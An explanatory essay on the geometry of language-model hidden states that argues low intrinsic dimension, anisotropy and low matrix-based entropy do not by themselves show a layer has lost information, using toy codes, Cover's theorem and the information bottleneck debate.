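# What low intrinsic dimension and anisotropy do not show about the information in a layer

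## Hidden states, their geometry and four meanings of "information"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To do this, it computes a series of long vectors, called hidden states, layer by layer. Researchers have studied the geometry of these vectors since about 2019 and have repeatedly found that they fill very little of the space available to them. The vectors may have 4,096 entries each but vary in only a dozen or so independent ways, or most of them may point in nearly the same direction. People often infer that such a layer holds less information than one whose states are more spread out. Whether they are right depends on what the measures of geometry detect and on what "information in a layer" means, a phrase researchers use in at least four senses.

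### From text to hidden states

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an embedding) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in content from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it reads, so every position carries a running sum, called the residual stream. The hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the value of that sum at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. It has $d$ entries, and this width is the same at every layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a score for each token that could come next.

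In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. The last token's state is therefore the only one that depends on the whole text, which is why Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) kept just that vector for each text in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. From 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens each, they got a cloud of 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions at each of 32 layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, used all the tokens of a single sequence as their points. Both groups report on the "representations" of a layer, but the first cloud shows how texts differ, while the second shows how tokens within one text differ.

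Measured intrinsic dimension also depends on where in the layer it is measured. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) measured it in the MLP output and in the residual stream after that output is added. They found a sharp rise and fall in the MLP output and a smoother curve in the residual stream. The residual stream is the relevant place to measure what a layer holds, because the MLP output is only the latest update. That update can have a very low intrinsic dimension while the residual stream still contains everything earlier layers added.

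### Measuring the shape of a cloud

Imagine hidden states scattered along a bent wire in a large room. One number, the distance along the wire, fixes a point, so the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the cloud is 1 however many coordinates the room has. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, work with a version that applies to each point separately, the pointwise dimension:

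$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the distribution that lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Halving the radius leaves half of that share on a wire, a quarter on a sheet, and $2^{-d}$ on a $d$-dimensional set. ID is therefore a local quantity, and the usual estimators infer it from the distances between a point and its near neighbours. No finite sample reaches the limit $r \to 0$, and for text the limit would be useless anyway. Schulte and Rügamer point out that texts are finite strings of tokens, so the possible hidden states are countably many separate points and their exact dimension is zero at every layer. An ID estimate instead describes the shape of the cloud at roughly the spacing of the sampled points.

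The textbook definition of ID contains the word "information", which may cause some of the confusion. Joshi and colleagues say that a set of points has intrinsic dimension $d$ if the points lie "entirely, without information loss" within a $d$-dimensional manifold (a smooth curved surface, possibly of many dimensions). Here, "information" means the position of each point. An ID of 12 therefore means that 12 well-chosen coordinates locate every vector in the neighbourhood exactly, which is, if anything, evidence against interpreting a low ID as a loss of information.

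Effective dimension counts straight directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first one captures as much of the variance as possible, the next as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of the covariance matrix. A PCA count is the smallest number of axes whose variances add up to some fraction of the total, often 90%. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) has a worked case from an unusual architecture with one wide state vector: 1,131 of 2,496 components cover 90% of the variance, and 2,099 cover 99%. The choice of threshold nearly doubles the answer. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

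$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If $m$ directions share the variance equally, PR equals $m$. Low-variance directions add little to PR. For example, if three directions have variances 98, 1 and 1, PR is about 1.04, although the points differ along all three.

ID and effective dimension can differ greatly. A circle has an ID of 1 and an effective dimension of 2. A curve that bends into every dimension of a 4,096-dimensional space still has an ID of 1, but its effective dimension may be in the thousands.

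Anisotropy is uneven spread over directions, and the older way to measure it is by angles. One takes pairs of hidden states and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

The average cosine is near 0 for vectors that point evenly in all directions and 1 for vectors that all point the same way. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) popularized the measure with results on models of the time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, random pairs of words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers usually picture such vectors as lying in a narrow cone. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at first treated the cone as a defect because it spoils comparisons by similarity, but later work has given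 several reasons to doubt that view.

The other measure of anisotropy is $\sigma_1^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of a matrix $\mathbf X$ whose rows are the hidden states, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. It gives the fraction of the states' total squared length that lies along the direction with the largest share. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) defines it on centred data, with the average vector subtracted, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues leave the average in. This difference matters a lot because a small round ball of states far from the origin has a mean cosine and a singular-value share both close to 1, but no preferred direction once the average is subtracted.

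Matrix-based entropy uses the whole list of shares. With $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, it is

$$H(\mathbf X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

This entropy is zero when one direction carries all the squared length and $\log r$ when $r$ directions share it equally. The formula is Shannon's, but the $p_j$ are shares of squared length, not probabilities of different inputs. A layer that output random noise unrelated to the text would score close to the maximum.

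On the same matrix, the last three measures all summarise the same list of values $p_j$. The anisotropy is $p_1$, the participation ratio (for centred data) is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, and the entropy is the formula above. A report that all three moved together is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Concentration along a few dominant directions reduces effective dimension but does not by itself reduce intrinsic dimension (ID). The literature sometimes conflates the two. Bernas and colleagues, for example, write that such concentration effectively reduces intrinsic dimension. Shrinking one direction of a cloud of points by a factor of a thousand leaves the pointwise dimension unchanged, because the points still differ along that direction, although an ID estimate from widely spaced samples may miss this variation.

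### The finding that prompts the question

Geometric compression here means a fall in an ID estimate, effective dimension or matrix-based entropy from one layer to another, or a rise in anisotropy. A geometry profile is the curve of one such measure against depth. ID is typically low in every layer, but rises to a peak and then falls. Cheng and colleagues found IDs on the order of 10 in five models with 4,096-dimensional states, with a peak that in most of them began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Joshi and colleagues put most estimates between 5 and 37 across 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, which is 1–3% of the width, or about one thirty-fifth of it in GPT-2. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* describes a similar expansion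 and contraction in transformers for proteins and images. Other measures can behave differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the matrix-based entropy of a text's tokens collapse in the middle layers, which overlap with the layers where Cheng and colleagues saw ID peak. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups measured different point clouds. But if both curves tracked the amount of information in a layer, they would imply that the same layers contain both a lot of information and very little.

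### Four things "information" can mean

A doctor dictates a page of notes about a patient, and a secretary takes it down in unambiguous shorthand. Does the sheet contain the information that the patient is allergic to penicillin? Someone who knows the shorthand can reconstruct the dictation word for word, so the sheet determines the original, and for that reason it also settles the question of the allergy. The receptionist, who cannot read shorthand, learns nothing about the allergy from it. The pharmacist downstairs fills the prescription without opening the file, so the sheet makes no difference to what the patient gets. Now suppose that the clinic shreds the sheet and puts a red allergy sticker on the prescription instead. Nobody can recover the dictation any more, but the sticker still settles the allergy, the receptionist can read it, and the pharmacist acts on it. (Shorthand also takes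 up much less paper than longhand, and no one concludes from this that part of the notes is missing.)

One question about the information in a hidden state is whether the state determines the input text. It does if the map from texts to states is injective, meaning that no two different texts lead to the same state. For a given set of texts, the map is either injective or not, but even if it is, recovering the text from the state may be hard. For the state at position $t$, "the text" means only the tokens up to $t$. Whether trained transformers have this property can be investigated by proof and by trying to recover texts from their states.

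The Shannon information in a state $h$ about a property $Y$ of the text, such as its language or sentiment, is the mutual information $I(Y;h)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h)$. This is the amount by which $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for a reader with unlimited computing power. If the state determines the text and the text fixes $Y$, then $I(Y;h)=H(Y)$, the maximum possible. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that reconstructing the input is the most fine-grained task possible, and that two representations with the same information for that task have the same information about every property the input fixes. Two representations with the same information about $Y$ can still differ in their information for reconstruction, because one may keep everything about $Y$ and drop the rest.

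Computing on data cannot add Shannon information, a result called the data processing inequality. In a transformer, this applies to the states at all positions of a layer taken together. A single position's state can gain information, because attention brings in content from other positions. A layer-by-layer profile of last-token states could therefore show real increases in Shannon information, even though the layer as a whole can only keep or lose it.

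Usable information is what a stated class of readers can extract. The definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let $\mathcal V$ be a set of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the values of $Y$, either from the state or from nothing at all ($\varnothing$), and the class must let a predictor ignore the state if it wants to. Then

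$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)$$

The first line is the smallest average log-loss that any allowed predictor achieves. The second is how much the state reduces that loss compared with guessing from base rates. If half of a set of reviews are positive, guessing from the base rate gives a loss of 1 bit per review. If the best linear probe reduces this to 0.3 bits, the state holds 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about sentiment. When all predictors are allowed, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. With linear predictors that make Gaussian forecasts of fixed variance, it gives the $R^2$ of linear regression, up to scale.

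Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a text has the same mutual information with any label whether or not it is encrypted, but decrypting it makes the label far easier to predict. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, notes that a one-to-one scrambling of a hidden state destroys usable information but leaves Shannon information unchanged. So when a linear probe predicts a property less well at layer 20 than at layer 10, the state may have lost information about that property, or it may still hold that information in a different form.

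Comparing separate probes of the word embeddings and a deeper layer also penalises the layer for dropping word identity, even where it has gained something from context. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a refinement by Hewitt and colleagues (2021) that measures what a layer adds to the embeddings. One probe reads the embeddings alone, another reads the embeddings and the layer together, and the difference is the layer's contribution. With this refinement, deeper layers carried more than the separate comparison had suggested.

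The last meaning of "information" is the information that later layers use. It cannot be computed from the state alone, because it is a causal claim that changing what the state encodes about $Y$ changes the model's output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that probes can reveal features a model does not use for its task. *Represented but Ignored* distinguishes cases where the state encodes a property of the speaker's intonation in a form that linear readers cannot access from cases where they can access it but the model does not use it. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) gives weaker evidence. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B, a recent open model, reached 66.7% on a three-way task about how prominent a word is, but the model did not report this information when prompted. This shows a gap between what a probe can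 read and what the model can report, though the model might still use the information to predict the next word.

The information a model uses need not be linearly usable either, because later layers are nonlinear and may rely on something that no linear probe finds. Shannon information sets the only firm limit, since no later layer can use a distinction that is missing from all the states it receives.

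### The inference under test

Researchers usually make the step from shape to information by using the word "compress", and seldom by giving an argument with premises. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), a study that compares model states with human brain activity, describes language models as compressing information when they map text onto low-dimensional manifolds. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that average intrinsic dimension rose early in training and fell later, and they interpreted the fall as the model compressing information into more compact concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an information compression phase just before a model commits to an answer, but warn that their evidence is correlational.

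Cheng and colleagues come closest to claiming outright that information is lost. They found that texts which are nearest neighbours at the intrinsic dimension peak tend to lie far apart in the first layer, and concluded that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. This shows that the model has rearranged the texts, but not that it has lost information, because an injective map can reorder neighbours to any extent. Their conclusion also fits poorly with the usual inference from low dimension to lost information, since the supposed loss occurs where the dimension is highest.

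A stronger but still incomplete argument compares layers within one model, using the same texts and estimator. If layer B has a lower dimension than layer A, the states at B have fewer independent ways to differ. Every real reader has limited precision, and at resolution $\varepsilon$ a $d$-dimensional cloud of unit size has only about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ distinguishable positions, so each lost dimension divides that number by $1/\varepsilon$. On this argument, texts that were distinct at A become indistinguishable at B, so B holds less information about the text, and dips in a geometry profile mark the layers where the model has discarded content. A similar argument for anisotropy is that directions with little variance fall below the reader's precision and are lost. Precision does matter, but whether having fewer positions makes texts collide depends on how many positions the texts need,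 which the argument leaves open.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different readings of the conclusion. Mathematical arguments and attempts to recover the input text from hidden states address whether the state determines the input, and so bear on the Shannon information it carries about any property of the text. Networks trained for the purpose allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows which properties help with the task and which the network can drop. Probes measure usable information, which is always relative to the probe. Ablations, which remove a direction or a component and measure the damage, address what later layers use. Studies of the metrics, coordinates, samples and estimators test the premise that the layer's geometry changed in the way the number indicates. Layer surveys compare geometry profiles with probe or task scores, so they can establish a correlation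 with usable information but cannot by themselves show where a model holds its knowledge.

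## Mathematical arguments: why few dimensions can carry all the information

The argument from limited resolution is based on the number of positions available in a cloud of hidden states, but it leaves out the number needed for the texts. It helps to estimate the number needed first.

### Entropy under a one-to-one map

Let $X$ be an input drawn from a discrete set, where input $x$ has probability $p(x)$, and let $T=f(X)$ be the hidden state that a deterministic map $f$ assigns to it. The entropy $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ is, roughly, the number of bits it takes on average to specify the input. If $f$ is injective, each state comes from exactly one input, so the state $f(x)$ occurs with probability $p(x)$. The sum for $H(T)$ then contains the same terms as the sum for $H(X)$, and the two entropies are equal. Because $f$ is deterministic, the input leaves no uncertainty about the state,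 so $H(T\mid X)=0$ and

$$I(X;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid X)=H(X).$$

The proof does not use distance, angle or dimension. Eight equally likely texts carry 3 bits whether their states are the corners of a cube, eight points on a line, or eight points a micron apart.

A map can also lose information and still have a higher participation ratio. Suppose a second map merges the eight texts into four pairs and sends each pair to a different one of four perpendicular vectors of equal length. The participation ratio is 1 for the marks on the ruler and 3 for the four vectors, but the second map loses one bit of information.

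When a map merges inputs, it loses $H(X)-H(T)=H(X\mid T)$ bits, the uncertainty that remains about which of the merged inputs occurred. This loss can be tiny. If a map merges just two of $2^{20}$ equally likely texts, the input is one of those two with probability $2^{-19}$, and one bit is lost in that case, so the average loss is about two millionths of a bit. A single collision therefore disproves injectivity but gives very little evidence about how much information is lost.

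The intuition that fewer dimensions hold less information comes from continuous inputs, where it is often right. If every point of a sheet is a possible input, projecting the sheet onto a line maps whole lines of inputs to single points. According to *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013), such projections lose an infinite amount of information when inputs are real-valued, as does rounding.

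Unlike the points of a plane, the texts up to any given length are finite in number. If we project finitely many points in a plane onto a line with a random direction, two of them collide only if the line is perpendicular to the segment between them. Each pair rules out only one direction, so a random choice avoids all the ruled-out directions with probability one. The same reasoning works from 4,096 dimensions down to one. The projection keeps every text distinct, although it may leave some of them extremely close together.

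### Dimension zero, and dimension at a finite scale

Schulte and Rügamer observe that the exact dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero at every layer, and the proof is short. Suppose a state occurs with probability $c>0$. Any ball around it, however small, then has probability at least $c$. As $r$ shrinks to 0, the numerator of the pointwise dimension, $\log\mu(B(x,r))$, stays between $\log c$ and 0 while the denominator, $\log r$, goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. Their lemma covers prompts of every finite length and states at every position.

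A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, and if all are equally likely, each carries 312 bits. Their hidden states form a set of dimension zero, but an injective model would still give each text its own state.

A reader may feel that this wins on a technicality. A beach consists of finitely many grains of sand, and it is still sensible to call it a surface. The objection is a good one, and information theory has a precise version of it. Geiger and Koch (2017), in *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, trace the idea to Alfréd Rényi, who proposed an "information dimension" in 1959. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) gives the definition for a single real variable $Z$:

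$$d(Z)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{H(\lfloor nZ\rfloor/n)}{\log n}$$

Here $\lfloor nZ\rfloor/n$ is $Z$ rounded down to a grid with spacing $1/n$, coordinate by coordinate if $Z$ is a vector. For a continuous $d$-dimensional cloud, the entropy of the rounded value is about $d\log_2 n$ plus a constant, so halving the spacing adds about $d$ bits. Geiger and Koch show that, for random processes, measuring how fast the number of required bits grows as the allowed error shrinks gives the same dimension.

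Information dimension is therefore the rate at which bits accumulate as the grid gets finer. For a finite set of hidden states, the entropy of the rounded state rises while the grid is coarser than the gaps between states, then levels off at $H(T)$ once every state has its own cell. An ID estimate describes how steeply the entropy rises, while the amount of information is $H(T)$ itself. Two layers can reach the same $H(T)$ at different rates, and the one with the lower dimension needs a finer grid to get there.

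The more texts there are to tell apart, the finer the grid has to be. For the 10,000 texts of Cheng and colleagues, with IDs on the order of 10, a coarse grid could be enough. Ten coordinates with only three distinguishable levels each give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ positions. That is enough for every text to have its own position, though it doesn't prove that the model separates them this way.

The set of $10^{94}$ texts is more demanding. In a flat ten-dimensional box, each coordinate would have to carry about 31 bits. But nothing obliges the states to lie in a flat box. Take a cube with sides of length 1, divide it into 1,000 cells with sides of 0.1, and thread a wire through the centre of every cell. The wire has an ID of 1, yet at a resolution of 0.1 it offers 1,000 positions, as many as the whole cube. A straight wire of length 1 offers ten. The count $\varepsilon^{-d}$ holds for a set of unit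 size, and a set folded into thousands of dimensions can be enormously longer than that. (An estimator whose sample points lay more than 0.1 apart would return something near 3 for the threaded wire.)

### A signal in 0.01% of the variance

Effective dimension and anisotropy have a different weakness, which a toy code with two directions shows. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the hidden state be

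$$x=(10a,\;0.1b).$$

The variances along the two axes are 100 and 0.01. The first axis has 99.99% of the total, and the participation ratio is $100.01^2/(100^2+0.01^2)\approx 1.0002$. By any of the usual measures, this is a one-dimensional cloud with a negligible wobble. The state nevertheless carries 2 bits, and the wobble is one of them. Someone who "cleans up" the data by keeping the leading principal component discards half of the information. (Rescaling both axes to equal variance would raise the participation ratio to 2 and change the information not at all.)

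Whether we can read $b$ depends on the noise. If we add Gaussian noise to the second coordinate and guess $b$ from the sign of the result, the guess is wrong when the noise shifts the coordinate by more than 0.1 toward the opposite sign.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors in reading $b$ | Bits about $b$ left in the sign | Participation ratio of the noisy cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 in $10^{23}$ | 1.00 | 1.0002 |
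| 0.1 | 16% | 0.37 | 1.0004 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.005 | 1.02 |

With noise of 0.01, $b$ can be recovered almost perfectly from the low-variance direction. With noise of 1, guesses are barely better than chance. The error depends on the gap between the two values of $b$ relative to the noise, not on the share of variance along the first axis. Replacing $10a$ by $1000a$ would push the participation ratio still closer to 1 but leave the error column unchanged.

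The effective dimension in the last column rises as $b$ disappears, because the noise itself has variance. A layer can therefore gain effective dimension by becoming noisier. The rise is small here, but if effective dimension measured information, it would fall.

### Two sets of dimension one

A low-dimensional layer can hold all the Shannon information but have little of it in usable form, because it is packed too tightly for a linear probe to read. Low ID doesn't imply this, however, as a comparison of two one-dimensional sets shows.

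A one-dimensional hidden state can hold twenty independent bits, written one after another as a binary number between 0 and 1,048,575. A program can recover any of them with an integer division and a remainder. A linear probe, however, can only choose a threshold and predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other. A threshold at 524,288 recovers the leading bit perfectly. The second bit alternates over the four quarters of the range, so the best threshold gets 75% right. For the $k$-th bit the best accuracy is $\tfrac12+2^{-k}$, which is 62.5% for the third bit and 50.1% for the tenth. A researcher who examined this layer with linear probes would report that one bit is fully encoded, a few are weakly encoded and the rest are absent.

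Now bend the line. The moment curve in three dimensions consists of the points $(t,t^2,t^3)$. It also has an ID of 1. A linear probe is now a plane, and the side of the plane on which a point falls is the sign of

$$w_0+w_1t+w_2t^2+w_3t^3,$$

a cubic in $t$. A cubic can change sign three times, wherever one likes. Four points on the curve have at most three changes of label from one to the next, so a plane can separate them under any of the 16 possible labellings. For instance, to separate $t=1$ and $t=3$ from $t=2$ and $t=4$, put the roots at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The product $(t-1.5)(t-2.5)(t-3.5)$ is negative at 1 and 3 and positive at 2 and 4. Four points on a straight line allow only 8 of the 16 labellings, because a single threshold permits a single change.

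The general rule is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. For $N$ points in general position in $r$ dimensions (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

A plane can produce all 16 labellings of four points in three dimensions, as above. With five points it can produce 30 of the 32. If the points lie on the moment curve, the two it misses are the strictly alternating labellings, which need four changes of sign when a plane allows only three. In $r$ dimensions, a hyperplane can produce every labelling of up to $r+1$ points and exactly half the labellings of $2(r+1)$ points. In 4,096 dimensions those numbers are 4,097 and 8,194 points. The formula does not depend on intrinsic dimension, so the points may lie on a curve, as long as the curve bends into all $r$ dimensions.

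Cover's theorem concerns a fixed set of points under arbitrary labels, including meaningless ones, whereas a useful probe also has to work on new texts. A third one-dimensional set is more relevant to that requirement. It is a path along the edges of a 20-dimensional cube that visits each of the 1,048,576 corners once, changing one coordinate at each step (a Gray code). The path has an ID of 1 and carries the same twenty bits as the straight line, but each bit is now one of the coordinates, so twenty linear probes can read all of them without error.

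### What a layer can gain and lose

So far the map from input to state has been a single step, while a transformer has dozens. The data processing inequality governs what happens along the way. Write $S_\ell$ for the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer before, so whatever one could infer about the text from $S_{\ell+1}$, one could also infer from $S_\ell$ by running the layer first. Hence, in the form that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) give in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*,

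$$H(X)\ge I(X;S_1)\ge I(X;S_2)\ge\dots\ge I(X;S_L).$$

Given this ordering, a quantity that falls in the middle layers and rises again later cannot be the Shannon information that a layer holds about the text. Many geometry profiles rise as well as fall, which counts against reading geometry profiles as profiles of information.

The chain does not constrain a single position, which is what most ID studies measure. In the example with 20 random tokens, the embedding at the last position carries the identity of the last token, which is 15.6 of the 312 bits. If all the texts end in a full stop, that embedding is the same for every text and carries no information. After attention has brought in content from the other positions, the last state may carry all 312 bits. Its ID estimate may well rise over the same layers, in which case dimension and information increase together because the state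 has received new content. This does not imply that a later fall in dimension removes that content. Even if the last position did lose some information, an earlier position might still hold it, and attention in the following layers could retrieve it.

If the map from texts to states is injective at every layer, the inequalities in the chain all become equalities, and the information is $H(X)$ at every layer. A geometry profile that varies with depth therefore cannot be tracking the information. There is a proof that standard transformer language models are injective for almost all settings of their weights.

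Researchers had a version of this dispute around 2018 over the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, whose history Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount. The theory held that a network first learns about the labels and then spends most of its training discarding information about the inputs. The leading evidence came from a small classifier with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The experimenters divided each unit's range into 30 bins and found that the entropy of the binned activations fell during training. When a second group retrained the network with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) instead of tanh units, it classified about as well, but the entropy did not fall.

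A more basic problem was that the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations could not have fallen. The tanh function is strictly increasing, so for almost all weights the network sends different inputs to different activations, even in its layer of three units. With $n$ equally likely inputs, the mutual information is therefore $\log n$ throughout training. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves the continuous case for tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU units, and concludes that an estimate of this mutual information reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true value.

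The binned entropy still measured a real change. As training went on, inputs with the same label moved close together and fell into the same bins. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, this clustering produced the curves, and a deterministic network can cluster its inputs without losing any information about them. The binned values do not obey the data processing inequality. Treating the clustering as a loss of information is very nearly the same mistake as inferring a loss from low ID or anisotropy. Both mistake a change in how the states are arranged for a change in what they determine.

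Other researchers added Gaussian noise to the output of every unit, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. They observed compression during training in these noisy networks and traced it to the same clustering. Once there is noise, the information in a layer depends on its geometry, because noise makes nearby points harder to distinguish.

### Matrix-based entropy is a different quantity

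Matrix-based entropy is easy to mistake for a measure of Shannon information because of its name and formula. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, introduced it to avoid estimating probabilities. They take the matrix of similarities between all pairs of data points, scale it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues (for plain inner products, these are the shares $p_j$ defined earlier). Rotating the data leaves the result unchanged. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, call the version with Shannon's formula a "spectral measure of diversity", which is a fair description.

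*Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (Bach, 2022) shows that it does equal Shannon entropy when distinct inputs map to perpendicular unit vectors, because the eigenvalues are then the probabilities of the inputs. If two equally likely inputs instead map to unit vectors with cosine $c$ between them, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$.

- At $c=0$, the matrix-based entropy is 1 bit.
- At $c=0.6$, it is 0.72 bits.
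- At $c=0.99$, it is 0.045 bits.

The vectors differ in every row, so the Shannon information about which input occurred is always 1 bit. The gap between the two measures is larger for the two-direction code, which has a matrix-based entropy of 0.0015 bits and a Shannon entropy of 2 bits. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to the second coordinate raises the matrix-based entropy to 0.08 bits.

Hidden states could be in Bach's special case only for small sets of inputs. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular vectors, so the matrix-based entropy of a layer that wide never exceeds 12 bits, while 20 random tokens carry 312 bits. Bach also shows that the two entropies approach each other as one narrows the kernel, the function that scores how similar two inputs are, until distinct inputs count as nearly unrelated. But a researcher who computes this entropy from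 the hidden states' inner products has no kernel width to adjust.

### When compression does lose information

None of this makes geometry irrelevant. There are three circumstances in which packing states more tightly has a real cost.

**Noise or rounding larger than the separation.** In the table above, $b$ is lost once the noise is much larger than the gap between its two values. Rounding can do the same without any randomness. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. If the two-direction code has a fainter second signal, $x=(10a,\,0.001b)$, storing it in bfloat16 preserves $b$, because the format gives small numbers the same relative precision as large ones. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, then for $a=1$ the coordinates are 7.0718 and 7.0704, in an order that depends on $b$. The numbers bfloat16 can represent between 4 and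 8 are 0.03125 apart, so both coordinates round to 7.0625 and $b$ can't be recovered.

The rotation changed no distance, eigenvalue or dimension, but each coordinate now had to hold both a large number and a small difference. A low-variance direction is therefore at risk from rounding when it shares coordinates with a dominant one, and we cannot tell whether it does from a measure that rotation leaves unchanged. In a real model, the difference between two texts is usually spread over thousands of coordinates, and some of it survives if the texts round to different values in even one of them. Total loss through rounding is therefore harder than the toy case suggests, though this does not establish how much of the difference later layers can still use.

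**Exact collapse.** If two inputs reach the same state, no reader can tell them apart. ReLU units make this easy in networks without a residual stream, since two inputs that differ only in the units below zero come out identical. For two different states $h$ and $h'$ to merge in a transformer, the updates $F(h)$ and $F(h')$ that the layer adds to them must satisfy

$$F(h)-F(h')=h'-h$$

in every coordinate. A layer may well learn to cancel most of a difference, but cancelling all of it takes an exact coincidence or help from rounding. To find a collapse, one has to look for pairs of texts with the same state. Averages over the cloud, such as the mean cosine or the participation ratio, would hardly register one.

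**A linear readout cannot recover more independent quantities than the rank.** The rank is the number of linearly independent directions in which the states vary, however slightly. If the states span $r$ directions, a linear map can produce at most $r$ numbers that vary independently, and any others are fixed combinations of those. Yes-or-no properties obey a similar limit. Each linear probe divides the space with a hyperplane, and $k$ hyperplanes divide $r$ dimensions into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{k}{i}$ regions. Reading $k$ independent properties takes one region for each of the $2^k$ combinations, which requires $r\ge k$. Twenty properties need 1,048,576 regions, but twenty thresholds cut a line into only 21 pieces, and twenty planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 1,351. This is why linear probes cannot read all twenty bits from the straight line but can read them from the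 walk around the 20-dimensional cube, which has the same ID but spans 20 directions.

The final step of a language model is a linear readout that scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. The vocabulary is far larger than the dimension of the hidden state. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) covers the smallest cases. With a two-dimensional state and three tokens, all six rankings of the tokens are possible. With four tokens, the lines along which two scores tie divide the plane into at most 12 sectors, so at least half of the 24 rankings cannot occur. A token may also be unable to rank first for any state, though the paper reports that this seldom happens in real models.

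The limit is milder when only a few of the quantities matter at a time. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, ask how wide the state must be for the model to spread its prediction evenly over any chosen set of $k$ tokens and give the others nothing. They prove that $2k$ dimensions suffice, regardless of the size of the vocabulary. The proof goes through polytopes with their corners on a moment curve, and the idea is short. Give token $j$ the output vector $(t_j,t_j^2,\dots,t_j^{2k})$, with a different $t_j$ for each token. Its score is then a polynomial of degree $2k$ in $t_j$, and the hidden state supplies the coefficients. Choose the coefficients of

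$$-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(t-s_i)^2,$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_k$ belong to the chosen tokens. This is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at all others. (The constant term is missing from the score, but it would shift every token equally, and the conversion to probabilities ignores such shifts.) The chosen tokens tie for first place, and lengthening the state drives the probability of the rest towards zero.

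A state with 4,096 entries could thus single out any set of up to 2,048 tokens if the earlier layers produced exactly the right vector. If they can only approximate that vector, the guarantee of Zucchet and colleagues requires more dimensions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by $k$. Both results depend on how many dimensions the final states span. If the states spanned only 20, they could single out arbitrary sets of at most ten tokens. An ID of 20 does not impose this limit if the states lie on a curved surface that spans all 4,096 dimensions.

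## Recovering the input text from hidden states

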